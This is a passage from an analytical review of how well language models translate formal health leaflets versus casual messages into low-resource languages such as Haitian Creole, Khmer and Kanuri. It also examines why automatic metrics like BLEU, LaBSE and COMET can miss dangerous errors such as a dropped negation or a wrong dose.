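Better evidence of a difference comes from comparing prompts that only describe the situation ("a conversation between two female friends") with prompts that give full instructions. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, the description gave 69% to 86% of the benefit of a full instruction, but in Khmer and Javanese it gave only 46% and 42%. The model seems to associate friendship with casual speech in all five languages, but in Khmer and Javanese it less often uses the right forms of address. Both languages have elaborate levels of politeness, so their grammar may explain the difference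 as much as the shortage of text does. Even with full instructions, Gemma 3 27B scored 80.2 for tone in Khmer and 84.4 in Javanese, compared with 98.3 in French. Gemma 4 31B, however, scored about 95 in both Khmer and Javanese.

Small models can also write in the wrong language or fail to translate at all. Without instructions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B did this for 7.0% of the Javanese sentences. Adding an instruction about tone raised the rate to 45.5%, often because the model wrote Indonesian. A clinic that asked such a model for a friendly, simple translation might get a worse one than if it had asked only for a translation.

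Performance on informal text also varies among languages that have plenty of data. In a separate test of casual chat, Gemma 3 27B chose a formal style in 66% of the French sentences that required a choice between formal and informal, 68% of the Hindi ones, 3% of the Spanish ones and none of the Dutch ones. The more often the model defaulted to formality in chat, the worse it scored for tone on social media (a correlation of −0.96 across seven languages). There was no such link on news, where a formal style is right. So Spanish is an unusually favourable baseline for informal text, as it was for hospital instructions.

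### Rare terms in Greek and Kanuri

Patient leaflets are formal and contain few rare words. Two studies of single languages examine formal or specialised text that contains many. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested translation into English of two works by the second-century Greek physician Galen. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of bodily qualities in continuous prose, and the other work is a drug recipe book. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated ten passages of about 215 words from each work.

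Experts in ancient medicine marked the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced them. They deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, scaled to the length of the passage. Translations of the explanatory work averaged 95.2 out of 100 and had 5 critical errors, while those of the recipe book averaged 79.9 and had 57.

Very low scores on two passages dense with ingredient names pulled down the recipe book's average. GPT-5 made 13 critical errors in one of them, a 325-point penalty in roughly 215 words, and scored zero, while Gemini scored 65.8. Without those two passages, the recipe book averaged 91.4, less than 4 points below the explanatory prose. The rarity of a passage's terms, measured by how often they occur in surviving Greek texts, predicted failure almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.97).

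Recipe books are highly formulaic, so fixed patterns evidently do not prevent translation errors when the words are rare. Even the easier passages were less reliable than their averages suggest. Excluding the three hardest passages, Zainaldin and colleagues still found 8 critical errors in 21 recipe translations, compared with 5 in 30 translations of the explanatory work.

 

The models may also have seen published translations of *On Mixtures*, which has two recent English versions, while the recipe book has none. The models' wording was much closer to the reference translations for *On Mixtures*, even on passages where the experts rated the translations of both works about equally, which is consistent with some memorisation. The study shows that domain can make translations from Greek much worse, but Greek is its only source language, so it doesn't show whether the same recipes would be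 easier to translate from a high-resource language such as German.

Results for Kanuri, which nearly 10 million people speak around Lake Chad, appear to show the opposite. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate English sentences into Kanuri using a dictionary and example translations. One set of sentences used health and humanitarian terms, and the other used general words from the dictionary.

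| Sentences | chrF, no help | chrF, with examples | Meaning as good as a native translation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 13.6 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Health and humanitarian | 16.0 | 24.3 | 35% |
| Simple sentences from a language course | not reported | 32.6 | not reported |

The last column is an index based on blind comparisons, in which 100% would mean a judge could not tell the model's translations from a native speaker's. The specialised sentences did better on every measure in the table, but native speakers found their translations less fluent (9% against 15% on a similar index). The differences in both human measures are within the margin of error.

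Part of the advantage for health terms comes from the set-up. Shaw and colleagues put a glossary of the humanitarian terms into the model's instructions, and it often supplied whole phrases. The advantage was 2.4 points without any help and 5.2 with it. A hospital could do the same with its own glossary, but the result is not evidence that health text is inherently easier. The simple course sentences scored highest, which fits the idea that plain sentences help more than a formal subject does. The comparison again includes no high-resource language.

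Dialect complicates any test of style, as the Kanuri study also shows. The researchers chose sources based on a single dialect, Yerwa, which has had an official spelling since 1975. The native speakers still found words from other dialects in them and disagreed about which translation of a sentence sounded most natural. Official leaflets avoid much of this variation by following the standard form, unlike messages between relatives. Dialect variation also limits what can be concluded from Anyaegbuna and colleagues' high Arabic scores.

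### Three tasks in the same six languages

Ojewale and colleagues come closest to the full design, although they varied the task and not the style of the text. They tested six open-weight models on reading, school maths problems and following instructions that a program can check, in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

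| Task | Yoruba below English | Yoruba below Spanish | Hindi below Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 49.7 | 19.6 |
| School maths | 59.5 | 54.0 | 16.6 |
| Checkable instructions | 52.5 | 27.6 | 6.0 |

The gap barely depends on the task when measured from English, but when measured from Spanish it is almost twice as wide on reading and maths as on instructions. This interaction is real, but a good part of it probably arises because some scores were close to the lowest possible. In Yoruba, the models averaged 31% on reading, where guessing gives 25%, and 8% on maths. When a model scores that low, the gap mostly reflects its Spanish score, which averaged 81% on reading but only 45% on instructions.

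The reading passages are edited, professionally translated prose, yet they have one of the widest gaps. So for small open-weight models, carefully written text does not prevent a wide gap in a language as low-resource as Yoruba.

Da Silva and Eicher kept the articles the same and varied the type of question instead, and the size of the gap changed there too.

### Which comparisons support a smaller gap in formal text

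| Comparison | Same texts in well- and poorly supplied languages? | Effect of formal text on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer leaflets and vaccine statements | yes, but averages only | can't tell; probably little difference between the two |
| Law, medicine and literature | no | can't tell |
| News and fiction | partly (Bulgarian to Zulu) | little or none |
| How-to text and conversation | yes, but averages only | can't tell |
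| News and social media | partly (French to Ukrainian) | little or none, for tone |
| Greek prose and recipes | no | can't tell |
| Kanuri health and general sentences | no | can't tell |
| Reading, maths and instructions | yes | gap from Spanish wider on edited prose than on instructions, in small models |

None of these comparisons clearly shows a smaller gap in formal text. The closest evidence is that Gemma 3 27B had difficulty with tone in Khmer and Javanese, and that Skorobogat and colleagues found a large gap for open models on passages full of implied meaning and slang. Neither result has a matching score on leaflets.

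The news comparisons suggest the opposite, that informal or literary writing lowers scores by similar amounts in each language. They deserve more weight because they hold the languages and models fixed. If this pattern also holds for Haitian Creole, Anyaegbuna and colleagues may have found a small gap mainly because their models were strong, and only partly because their documents were formal. But the comparisons don't include the most important case, a language with as few resources as Creole that was tested on casual writing and has published scores for each kind of text.

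## Why plain, declarative text may be easier in every language

Leaflets could be easy for one or more of five reasons: the training text in low-resource languages is mostly formal, the sentences are simple, languages share technical terms, the words are common, or the documents may have been in the training data. Each reason supports parity only if it helps low-resource languages more than high-resource ones. If it helps every language equally, the gap stays, as it mostly did between news and fiction.

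### One piece of advice, written twice

Suppose a child develops a fever on Tuesday after a vaccination. The clinic's leaflet reads, "Call your doctor if your child's fever lasts more than two days." The child's grandmother texts the mother, "still burning up thurs? give the doc a shout". Both invented messages give the same advice. The table shows what could go wrong when a model translates them into a language with little data.

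| Part of the advice | Leaflet | Text message |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ill | "your child" leaves little room for error | there is no subject, so the model has to guess and may decide that the mother is ill |
| The fever | some West African languages use one everyday word for fever and malaria | a literal translation of "burning up" puts the child on fire |
| The time limit | the model may drop "more than" | the model may not recognise "thurs", and the two-day limit is clear only to someone who knows when the fever began |
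| What to do | Amharic has different forms of "call" for a man, a woman and a person one addresses politely, but a leaflet would normally use the polite one | a literal translation has the mother shouting at the doctor, and the right verb form depends on who is reading |

A model can get the message wrong in more ways, and avoiding those errors takes knowledge that it gets mainly from casual writing. Errors in the leaflet are harder to notice. A mother would probably question an instruction to shout at the doctor, but a sentence missing "more than" still reads normally. Here the omission would only send the family to the doctor a day early, but in a dosing instruction it could do harm.

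### What the web contains in each language

The first explanation is that a model works best in the style most common in its training data. If most of the little Creole text online is edited, a model should handle a Creole leaflet nearly as well as a Spanish one, but do much worse on an informal Creole message.

Edited text does dominate in the smallest languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the web collection from which Zamir and colleagues took their word counts. In 1,320 of the collection's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible sites account for most of that share.

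*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for individual languages in another large collection. The first four rows below group documents by website, and the others group them by kind of writing, as labelled by a program.

| Language | Main kind of document | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bemba (Zambia) | Bible sites | 100% |
| Chokwe (Angola) | Bible sites | 98% |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | Bible sites | 93% |
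| Santali (India) | Wikipedia | 85% |
| Nepali | narrative | 84% |
| Somali | narrative | 77% |
| French | persuasion, then narrative | 32% and 25% |
| German | persuasion, then narrative | 31% and 27% |

"Narrative" here is most often news, and "persuasion" is largely product descriptions. Oepen and colleagues single out only Yiddish for its share of online discussion, at 20% of documents. Family chat is therefore probably a small share of online text in every language, but a small share of a large collection is still a lot of text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes version 2 of the same collection, which has about 402 million documents in French and 213,000 in Haitian Creole. One percent of the French documents is nearly 19 times the total number in Haitian Creole.

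These figures show that the text is edited, which supports only part of the explanation. Scripture is very different from a vaccine leaflet, and neither collection has a separate category for official notices or health leaflets. The published examples also leave out Haitian Creole and Tagalog, the two languages on which the finding of parity is based.

People who build translation systems from scripture complain about its mismatch with other kinds of text. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), on a language of north-eastern India, warns that religious text differs from conversation and news in vocabulary, register and sentence structure. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) shows how little non-religious text may be available. The researchers collected 38,578 sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole with their translations.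 Of these, 29,876 came from the Bible and about 7,100 from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which are less formal and also discuss money, transport and relationships. Only about 1,600 came from a dictionary with sentences on food, family and work, and the researchers needed 1,000 of those for testing.

Results for Fon suggest that a familiar style can help models only once there is enough text to learn from. In version 2 of the HPLT collection, 96% of Fon documents come from religious sites, so the style of the Jehovah's Witnesses articles that da Silva and Eicher used should be familiar. Yet models gained almost nothing from reading an article in Fon. The whole Fon collection has only 1.2 million words, which is probably too few to learn the language in any style. Samoan, in which models gained as much from the article as in Portuguese, has 37 million words, and Haitian Creole has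 122 million. Gains don't closely follow the amount of text, however, as models gained very little in Ayacucho Quechua, which has 17 million words.

If this explanation is right, the gap should also grow as text becomes less like what is on the web. The news and fiction results mostly don't show this, although fiction is still edited prose. The explanation would be wrong if the gap between Spanish and Haitian Creole were as wide on leaflets as on family messages.

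### Short sentences and one meaning per word

A model has fewer ambiguities to resolve in a simple sentence. Technical writers were reducing ambiguity long before language models, by using controlled languages, which are restricted versions of ordinary ones. Simplified Technical English, which aircraft makers use for maintenance manuals, limits instructions to 20 words a sentence and gives each approved word one meaning. For example, "follow" means only "come after", so manuals use "obey" for instructions.

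Rewriting ordinary text in this way helps language models too. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, Ki and Carpuat (2025) tested 21 ways of having a model rewrite English text before translation, using three open-weight models and six target languages. Simplifying the text worked best among the methods that need no information about the translation system. It worked even better when the researchers used a program that predicts translation quality to judge how translatable each version was. Human raters found that the simplified texts and their translations largely kept the original meaning. That may not be good enough for a leaflet, where a simplifier could drop a clause about allergies.

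This is good evidence that simple text is easier to translate, but it doesn't show that simplicity narrows the gap. For that, simplifying would have to help more in Haitian Creole than in Spanish. This is plausible because a Spanish model has probably been trained on thousands of examples of "burning up" and its Spanish equivalents and gains little from simpler wording, while a Creole model may depend on it.

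In *A practical approach to language complexity*, Yasseri, Kornai and Kertész (2012) compared the Simple English Wikipedia, whose guidelines tell editors to use simple words and avoid idioms, with the main English edition. Sentences averaged 17.0 words in the simple edition and 25.2 in the main one, but the range of vocabulary differed by less than 1%.

They also calculated the Gunning fog index, a rough estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs:

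fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The Simple English Wikipedia scored 10.8 on the readability index and the main English edition scored 15.8, where a higher score means harder text. Its shorter sentences, averaging 17.0 words instead of 25.2, account for 3.3 of the 5 points (0.4 × 8.2). So the editors simplified the text mostly by shortening sentences, and unusual words remained. The index also doesn't measure idiom. Dickens's novels score 8.6, which rates them as easier than the Simple English Wikipedia, though few translators would find them easier. A hospital that checks its leaflets with a readability formula may therefore miss what gives a model the most trouble.

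Simplicity can't help a model that lacks the basics of a language. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested for these basics with pairs of sentences that differ in the form of one word, such as "The children are sick" and "The children is sick" in English. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table averages the largest model from each of six open-weight families, before the companies tuned them to follow instructions. Tokens are the pieces into which software splits text.

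| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% |
| up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% |

Few tasks are plainer than this one, yet the gap between the top and bottom groups is still over 32 points, which suggests that simplicity alone doesn't close gaps. However, the bottom group includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, which clinics don't need, and the largest proprietary models would probably do better. Haitian Creole is probably in the third group, judging by its HPLT word count. Its verbs don't change with their subject, so it also avoids the difficulty this task tests, which may be one reason why Creole is easier for models than its share of the web suggests.

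The simplicity explanation would fail if models translated long and short sentences into low-resource languages equally well when the words in both were equally common. The high legal scores on Sayeedi and colleagues' mismatched test sets are weak evidence against it, since legal sentences are long.

### Borrowed technical terms

Many languages borrow their medical words. "Vaccine" is *vaksen* in Haitian Creole, from French, so a model's knowledge of French can help it interpret the Creole word even if it has rarely seen it. An idiom such as "give the doc a shout" offers no such help, because idioms rarely have word-for-word equivalents in other languages. If this explanation is right, the gap for technical text should be small in languages that borrow their terms and larger in languages such as Icelandic, which tends to form new terms from its own words.

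Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, studied how much closeness to English helps translation. They had GPT-4 translate 1,000 English sentences from FLORES-200 into 88 languages and back, had Llama 2 do the same for 26 languages, and compared the results with the originals. For GPT-4, the average similarity of meaning was 0.96 out of 1 for Romance languages such as Spanish and 0.36 for the languages they grouped as Niger-Congo. One of their measures of closeness was how similarly two languages spell 207 basic words (English "nose" and German "Nase", for example), and it was among the strongest predictors of translation quality. Closeness to English also helped most in languages with little training data, as it would have to for the gap to be smaller.

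The evidence is less direct than it looks. The 207 words are everyday words, not technical terms. The spelling measure gives every language with a different alphabet the maximum distance from English, so it partly reflects which alphabet a language uses. Back-translation favours languages close to English, and both models are several generations old.

Haitian Creole complicates this explanation, because most of its everyday words come from French as well. Borrowing should therefore help with the grandmother's message almost as much as with the leaflet, apart from the idioms. In Tagalog, the advantage is more specific to medical text. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, keeping more English did not raise scores across the two low-resource languages combined, but models could still benefit from terms with a Creole spelling and a French origin. Both languages borrow heavily from major European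 languages, so a language that borrows less could show a wider gap.

Shared vocabulary can also mislead. Vaccine leaflets often mention preservatives, but the similar-looking French word *préservatif* means "condom". A model that relies on resemblance to fill gaps in its knowledge of Creole could confuse such words.

### When the words are rare

Galen's recipe book is a hard case for any claim that formal text is easy, because models failed on its rare words. Zainaldin and colleagues measured rarity as the share of words in each passage whose dictionary form occurs fewer than 50 times, or not at all, in a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek.

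The share of rare terms averaged 14% in Galen's explanatory work and 23.5% in the recipe book. It was 41% and 43% in the two passages where the models failed badly, and no higher than 24% in any other. Without those two passages, the near-perfect negative correlation between rarity and scores weakens to −0.71 across the remaining eight and narrowly misses statistical significance. So the study is good evidence that a very high density of rare terms causes failure, but weaker evidence that every small increase in rarity lowers scores.

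Most of the critical errors in the recipe book involved the names of minerals (20 of 57), plants (15) and properties of drugs (7). Scholars are unsure what some of these words mean, but the models also got many words wrong that have a clear English equivalent, such as *elelisphakos* (sage). These words stand for ordinary ideas, so they were hard because the models had seen too little of them.

Word rarity, unlike simplicity, gives a direct reason for the gap to vary with the type of text. The table uses word counts from version 2 of the HPLT collection to estimate how often a word would appear in a model's training data in each language if speakers of every language used it equally often. Companies do not publish their training data, so the figures show only relative scale.

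| Language | Words in the collection | A word used once per million words | A word used once per ten million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.86 trillion | 2.9 million times | 286,000 times |
| Spanish | 322 billion | 322,000 | 32,200 |
| Tagalog | 1.35 billion | 1,350 | 135 |
| Haitian Creole | 122 million | 122 | 12 |
| Yoruba | 43 million | 43 | 4 |
| Fon | 1.2 million | 1 | probably never |

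A model learns little more about a word from 2.9 million examples than from 322,000, but the difference between 12 and 122 examples could determine whether it learns the word at all. Words that are common in every language, such as "fever" and "doctor", should therefore produce a small gap between Spanish and Creole, and rare words a large one. A model may have learned the name of a rare side effect in Spanish but barely in Creole, even though the leaflet explains it in a short sentence.

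Shortening a sentence doesn't help with words a model hasn't learned, and in some languages models haven't learned even common words. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tested whether models can translate single words, such as the Malay for "rain", to and from more than 2,700 languages. Six leading models struggled, and scores on single words correlated with the quality of full-sentence translations.

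Casual words may be rare in this sense too. If most of a language's web text is scripture, then its word for "tummy ache" is rare online even though every parent uses it. The grandmother's message would then be full of rare words. However, fiction presumably uses rarer words than news, yet it barely widened the gap between Bulgarian and Zulu. A more direct test would be to score each leaflet by how rare its terms are in Creole text and see whether the gap to Spanish widens with rarity. If models handled leaflets on obscure diseases as well as those on flu vaccines, that would be evidence against the explanation.

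### Documents the model has seen before

The last explanation is contamination. A model that has trained on a leaflet's Creole translation could reproduce it without being able to translate a new leaflet. The same problem affects tests in many small languages, for which the Bible is often the only available text. *Omnilingual MT* notes that Bible translations exist in more than 2,000 languages and are easy to align verse by verse, but that testing on them introduces contamination and restricts the test to a narrow domain.

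Direct checks have found only modest signs of memorisation in current models. Shuffling the sentences of leaflets rarely changed scores, and models did nearly as well on articles newer than their training data. The models' translations of Galen's *On Mixtures* resembled the published ones, but scored only 13 to 36 against them on the 100-point BLEU scale. Zainaldin and colleagues would expect over 50 if the models were reproducing the published translations from memory. The worst errors also tended to occur with rare terms, which memorisation alone would not explain.

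When a language has little text, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorised a passage or learned the language from it. A leaflet makes up about 2,600 times as large a share of the Creole collection as a leaflet of the same length does of the Spanish one. A model may have learned the Creole for "booster dose" from the CDC's vaccine statements. It has learned the language if it can use the term correctly in a leaflet it has never seen, but if it can only repeat the sentences around the term, its good score will not carry over to new leaflets. Testing models on new leaflets that no one has yet translated would distinguish memorisation from learning. If familiarity explains the good scores, the gap between Spanish and Creole should widen on those leaflets.

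### What would carry over to a new leaflet

Of the possible explanations for the small gap, simple wording would be the most useful to hospitals, because they control how they write. If short sentences with clear subjects help, the small gap reflects a real ability that should extend to any text written the same way, including a plainly worded message. Models would still need a minimum knowledge of the language, which they seem to have in Haitian Creole and lack in Fon. Borrowed terms also help, but only in some languages, so parity in Creole and Tagalog would be weak evidence of parity in a language that coins its own words. If models do well because the web is full of edited text, the ability is real but narrow, and it does not extend to the grandmother's message.

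If parity depends on common words or familiar documents, it is less likely to hold for a leaflet about a new disease. The leaflet's key terms would be rare in every language and nearly absent in Creole, and models would have no earlier translation to learn from. The evidence that word rarity matters is stronger than the evidence that models rely on memory. So even if memory played no part in the results for vaccine and cancer leaflets, those results would be a poor guide to how well models would translate a leaflet in the first week of an outbreak, when clinics would need it within days.

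## Whether automatic scores detect dangerous translation errors

Studies that find parity in translation mostly use automatic scores, while those that find large gaps mostly use human graders. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had no bilingual readers, whereas professional translators graded the documents in the Seattle hospital study. The two studies also tested different systems, so the difference in grading can't explain the whole disagreement, but it could explain much of it if a translation can get a high automatic score despite containing a dangerous error.

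### Counting shared words with BLEU

BLEU compares a translation with a reference text by counting the word sequences they share: single words, pairs, threes and fours. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

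BP is a brevity penalty, which stops very short translations from scoring well. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the translation.

The table applies the formula to two invented instructions, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Each instruction has one dangerous version and one harmless version.

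| Original | Version compared with it | Effect on the meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 ml twice a day with food for seven days | Take 50 ml twice a day with food for seven days | ten times the dose | 80.7 |
| Take 5 ml twice a day with food for seven days | Take 5 ml two times a day with food for seven days | none | 63.4 |
| Do not take this medicine if you are allergic to eggs | Take this medicine if you are allergic to eggs | reversed | 80.1 |
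| Do not take this medicine if you are allergic to eggs | You should not use this medicine if you have an egg allergy | none | 22.4 |

The version with the wrong dose still matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 word pairs, 7 of 9 three-word sequences and 6 of 8 four-word sequences. The reversed warning loses points only for being two words short, because every sequence in it also occurs in the original. Both dangerous versions score higher than the harmless rewording and well above 50, the level Anyaegbuna and colleagues describe as strong word-level agreement. In a 1,000-word leaflet otherwise identical to its reference, dropping "do not" from one sentence would lower the score from 100 to 99.8.

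BLEU gives every word the same weight. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, a pilot study of palliative care summaries, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that a missing drug name lowers the score as much as a missing filler word. They also warn that many professional translators start from a machine draft, which the international standard for translation services allows. A reference translation made this way will share some wording with machine output, which will raise the machine's score for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

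### Comparing vectors with LaBSE and COMET

LaBSE avoids BLEU's dependence on exact wording. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Researchers at Google trained it on pairs of translated sentences, so that a sentence and its translation get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while unrelated sentences get vectors pointing in different ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

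similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In an invented example with three-number vectors, the first two numbers represent the topic of a sentence (medicine and eggs) and the third represents whether it permits or forbids something. "Take this medicine" might be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and "do not take this medicine" (0.9, 0.4, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98, although they give opposite advice. This is well above the 0.90 that Anyaegbuna and colleagues take as a sign of well-preserved meaning.

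The numbers in LaBSE's actual vectors don't have such simple meanings, and its score for this pair could be lower. But a warning and its opposite share their subject and nearly all their words. LaBSE was mostly trained to distinguish translations from sentences about something else, so it probably learned much more about subject matter than about negation.

COMET is the only one of the three scores trained on human ratings. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An encoder, a network similar to LaBSE's, turns the source text, the machine translation and the reference into separate vectors. A second, smaller network combines the three vectors into a single number. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and a human rating. COMET can therefore learn that some mistakes matter more than others, but only if the rated examples contain enough of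 those mistakes.

Most of the evidence suggests that automatic scores are poor at detecting small, serious errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, describes a 2021 contest to detect critical errors such as a removed negation or a wrong number. The best system for English to German had a Matthews correlation of 0.55 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In a separate test, a strong model that scores translations without a reference translation missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. Current models may do better, but German is one of the highest-resource languages, so results for Creole are unlikely to have been better at the time.

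Automatic scores catch gross failures better than subtler errors. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), every score rated the original translation above an unrelated text and above the same words in random order. The scores mostly did not penalise harmless changes, such as a different way of writing a name. But they often missed a wrong tense or an ancient word translated in its modern sense, and none was reliable for every kind of error.

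The human checks in *Omnilingual MT* had similar results. Automatic scores agreed with human judgement in most cases, but they didn't account for which words in a sentence mattered most. One translation deserved a very low mark because crucial information was missing or wrong, but its automatic scores were much higher than the graders expected. So a high average score is reasonable evidence that a set of leaflets is broadly well translated, but not that every leaflet is safe.

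### How back-translation can hide an error

Back-translation can hide errors, because a strong model can correct a weak translation when translating it back into English. For example, Google Translate tends to translate "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. One of the sentences that Nigatu and colleagues tested told patients that antibiotics given through a drip had improved their infection and that they were going home with more to take by mouth. In the Tigrinya version, the patient receives insecticide. A capable model could easily translate this back as "antibiotics," because "insecticide" makes no sense in a sentence about an infection that is getting better. The English would then match the original, and the score would be nearly perfect despite the error in the Tigrinya.

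The same can happen with bad grammar. A model translating clumsy Tagalog will usually produce fluent English, because it has learned to produce the most likely English sentence. Better models are better at inferring what a garbled sentence meant, so using one for back-translation could raise scores even if the Tagalog stayed the same.

The model has no reason to repair an error that still reads plausibly. In another of Nigatu and colleagues' examples, "strict non-weight bearing," an instruction to keep all weight off an injured limb, became "strict weight bearing." A careful model would translate this back as it stands, so detecting the error would depend on BLEU or LaBSE, which react only slightly to a missing "non." Back-translation can therefore miss plausible errors as well as the implausible ones that the model corrects.

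A person can detect more from the same back-translation than a similarity score can. A doctor who saw "strict weight bearing" on the discharge sheet of a patient with a broken leg would notice the error at once. Nigatu and colleagues cite earlier research in which back-translation helped physicians find critical errors. The parity study is thus weak partly because it used a similarity score, rather than a clinician, to check the English.

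In the parity study's third check, scores hardly changed when a different model did the back-translation. This check can reveal a mistake that only one model makes, but it can't detect models correcting translation errors as they back-translate. GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini are all good at guessing from context, so the scores would also have stayed the same if all three had corrected the errors equally well. A better check would be to have a bilingual person back-translate word for word, without improving anything.

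Anyaegbuna and colleagues can also reply that the professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 after back-translation. This shows that the method gives sound translations high scores. It doesn't show that bad translations get low scores, because a method that gave everything 0.93 would also have passed this check.

Researchers could test whether automatic scores detect dangerous errors by removing a "not" from one professional Creole leaflet, changing a dose in another, and measuring how far the back-translation scores fell. None of the five checks included deliberately damaged translations. If the scores fell by less than the 0.05 that Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat as meaningful, the parity result would be little evidence about dangerous errors in either Creole or Spanish.

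The models' translations also generally scored higher than the professional ones on BLEU after back-translation, averaging 54.9 to 68.7 against 43.9 to 55.8. Literal wording may explain this too, since *Omnilingual MT* found that automatic scores favour literal translations.

### Comparing scores between languages

Back-translation has one clear advantage for measuring a gap, because both texts are in English and LaBSE doesn't have to process Creole. COMET and comparisons between the models' translations do require the scoring model to process Creole and Tagalog, and scoring models are trained on the same unequal supply of text as the systems they score.

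*XQ-MEval* (2026) tests whether equally good translations get equal scores in different languages. The researchers started from professional translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Lao and Sinhala. They had GPT-4o insert serious errors, such as an omission or a false statement, and native speakers discarded any that didn't qualify. The researchers then combined up to five errors in a sentence to produce translations whose quality was known in advance and equal across languages.

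On the nine metrics examined, including COMET, translations with the same number of errors got different scores in different languages. Scores also fell faster in some languages than in others as errors were added. Rescaling the scores within each language reduced these differences. The low-resource languages' lower COMET scores in the parity study could therefore be partly due to COMET itself.

The same experiment shows how much averaging helps. Across the nine languages, COMET's rank correlation with the known quality was 0.89 when it scored whole simulated systems, but only 0.42 when it scored single translations. COMET is therefore quite good at identifying which of two systems makes fewer errors, but much worse at detecting whether a particular patient leaflet contains one.

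Results from African languages are the best evidence on how well automatic scores work where data are scarce. Li, Wang and their colleagues collected more than 63,000 human ratings of translated news sentences in 13 language pairs, and compared each automatic score with the ratings for ten of those pairs. The table shows rank correlations for five languages and the average for all ten. The last column shows how well two human graders agreed on a shared sample.

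| Language | BLEU | Standard COMET | COMET trained on African ratings | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Yoruba | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Twi | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Kikuyu | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Average of ten | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

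Standard COMET, which is supposed to improve on BLEU, did slightly worse on average. The comparison probably favours BLEU, because the researchers had removed translations that people rated highly but that overlapped very little with the reference, as well as those rated poorly that overlapped a lot. Even so, a correlation of 0.26 in Kikuyu is too low to be of much use. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a project on translating science into African languages, gives a likely reason, which is that COMET was trained on human ratings of mostly European languages. It also found that COMET can give good scores to text that reads fluently but departs from the source, and it uses chrF, which counts shared characters, as a safeguard.

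The version of COMET trained on ratings for African languages agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. So the problem is at least partly a lack of ratings, which more funding can fix. The exception is Emakhuwa, where the improvement was small. The new version's encoder was not trained on that language. Haitian Creole may pose a similar difficulty, since standard COMET's encoder was trained on roughly 100 languages, including Tagalog but not Haitian Creole.

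Using language models as judges may be more practical for such languages. With only five rated examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the specially trained score on average and did much better in Emakhuwa. Asking it to mark the errors before giving a score lowered its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.59, so listing errors doesn't necessarily make a judge better. Newer models probably agree more closely with people, but a judge could still have the same weaknesses as the model it marks.

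### Where scores and people marked the same text

Zainaldin and colleagues' study of translations of Galen's medical works is the most detailed comparison of automatic scores with experts' marks. It tested seven scores. The translations were into English, a high-resource language, which gave the scores an advantage. How closely the scores agreed with the experts depended on how much the translations varied in quality.

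| Score | Explanatory work (all translated well) | Recipe book (quality varied widely) | Both works |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, which compares word vectors | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Judged by their correlation with the experts' marks, the automatic scores could distinguish terrible translations from decent ones in the recipe book. In the explanatory work, where nearly all the translations were good, none of the seven scores correlated significantly with the marks. The parity study is more like the explanatory work, since most of its scores are high and close together. A difference of a few thousandths between Creole and Spanish in that study may not show which translation is better.

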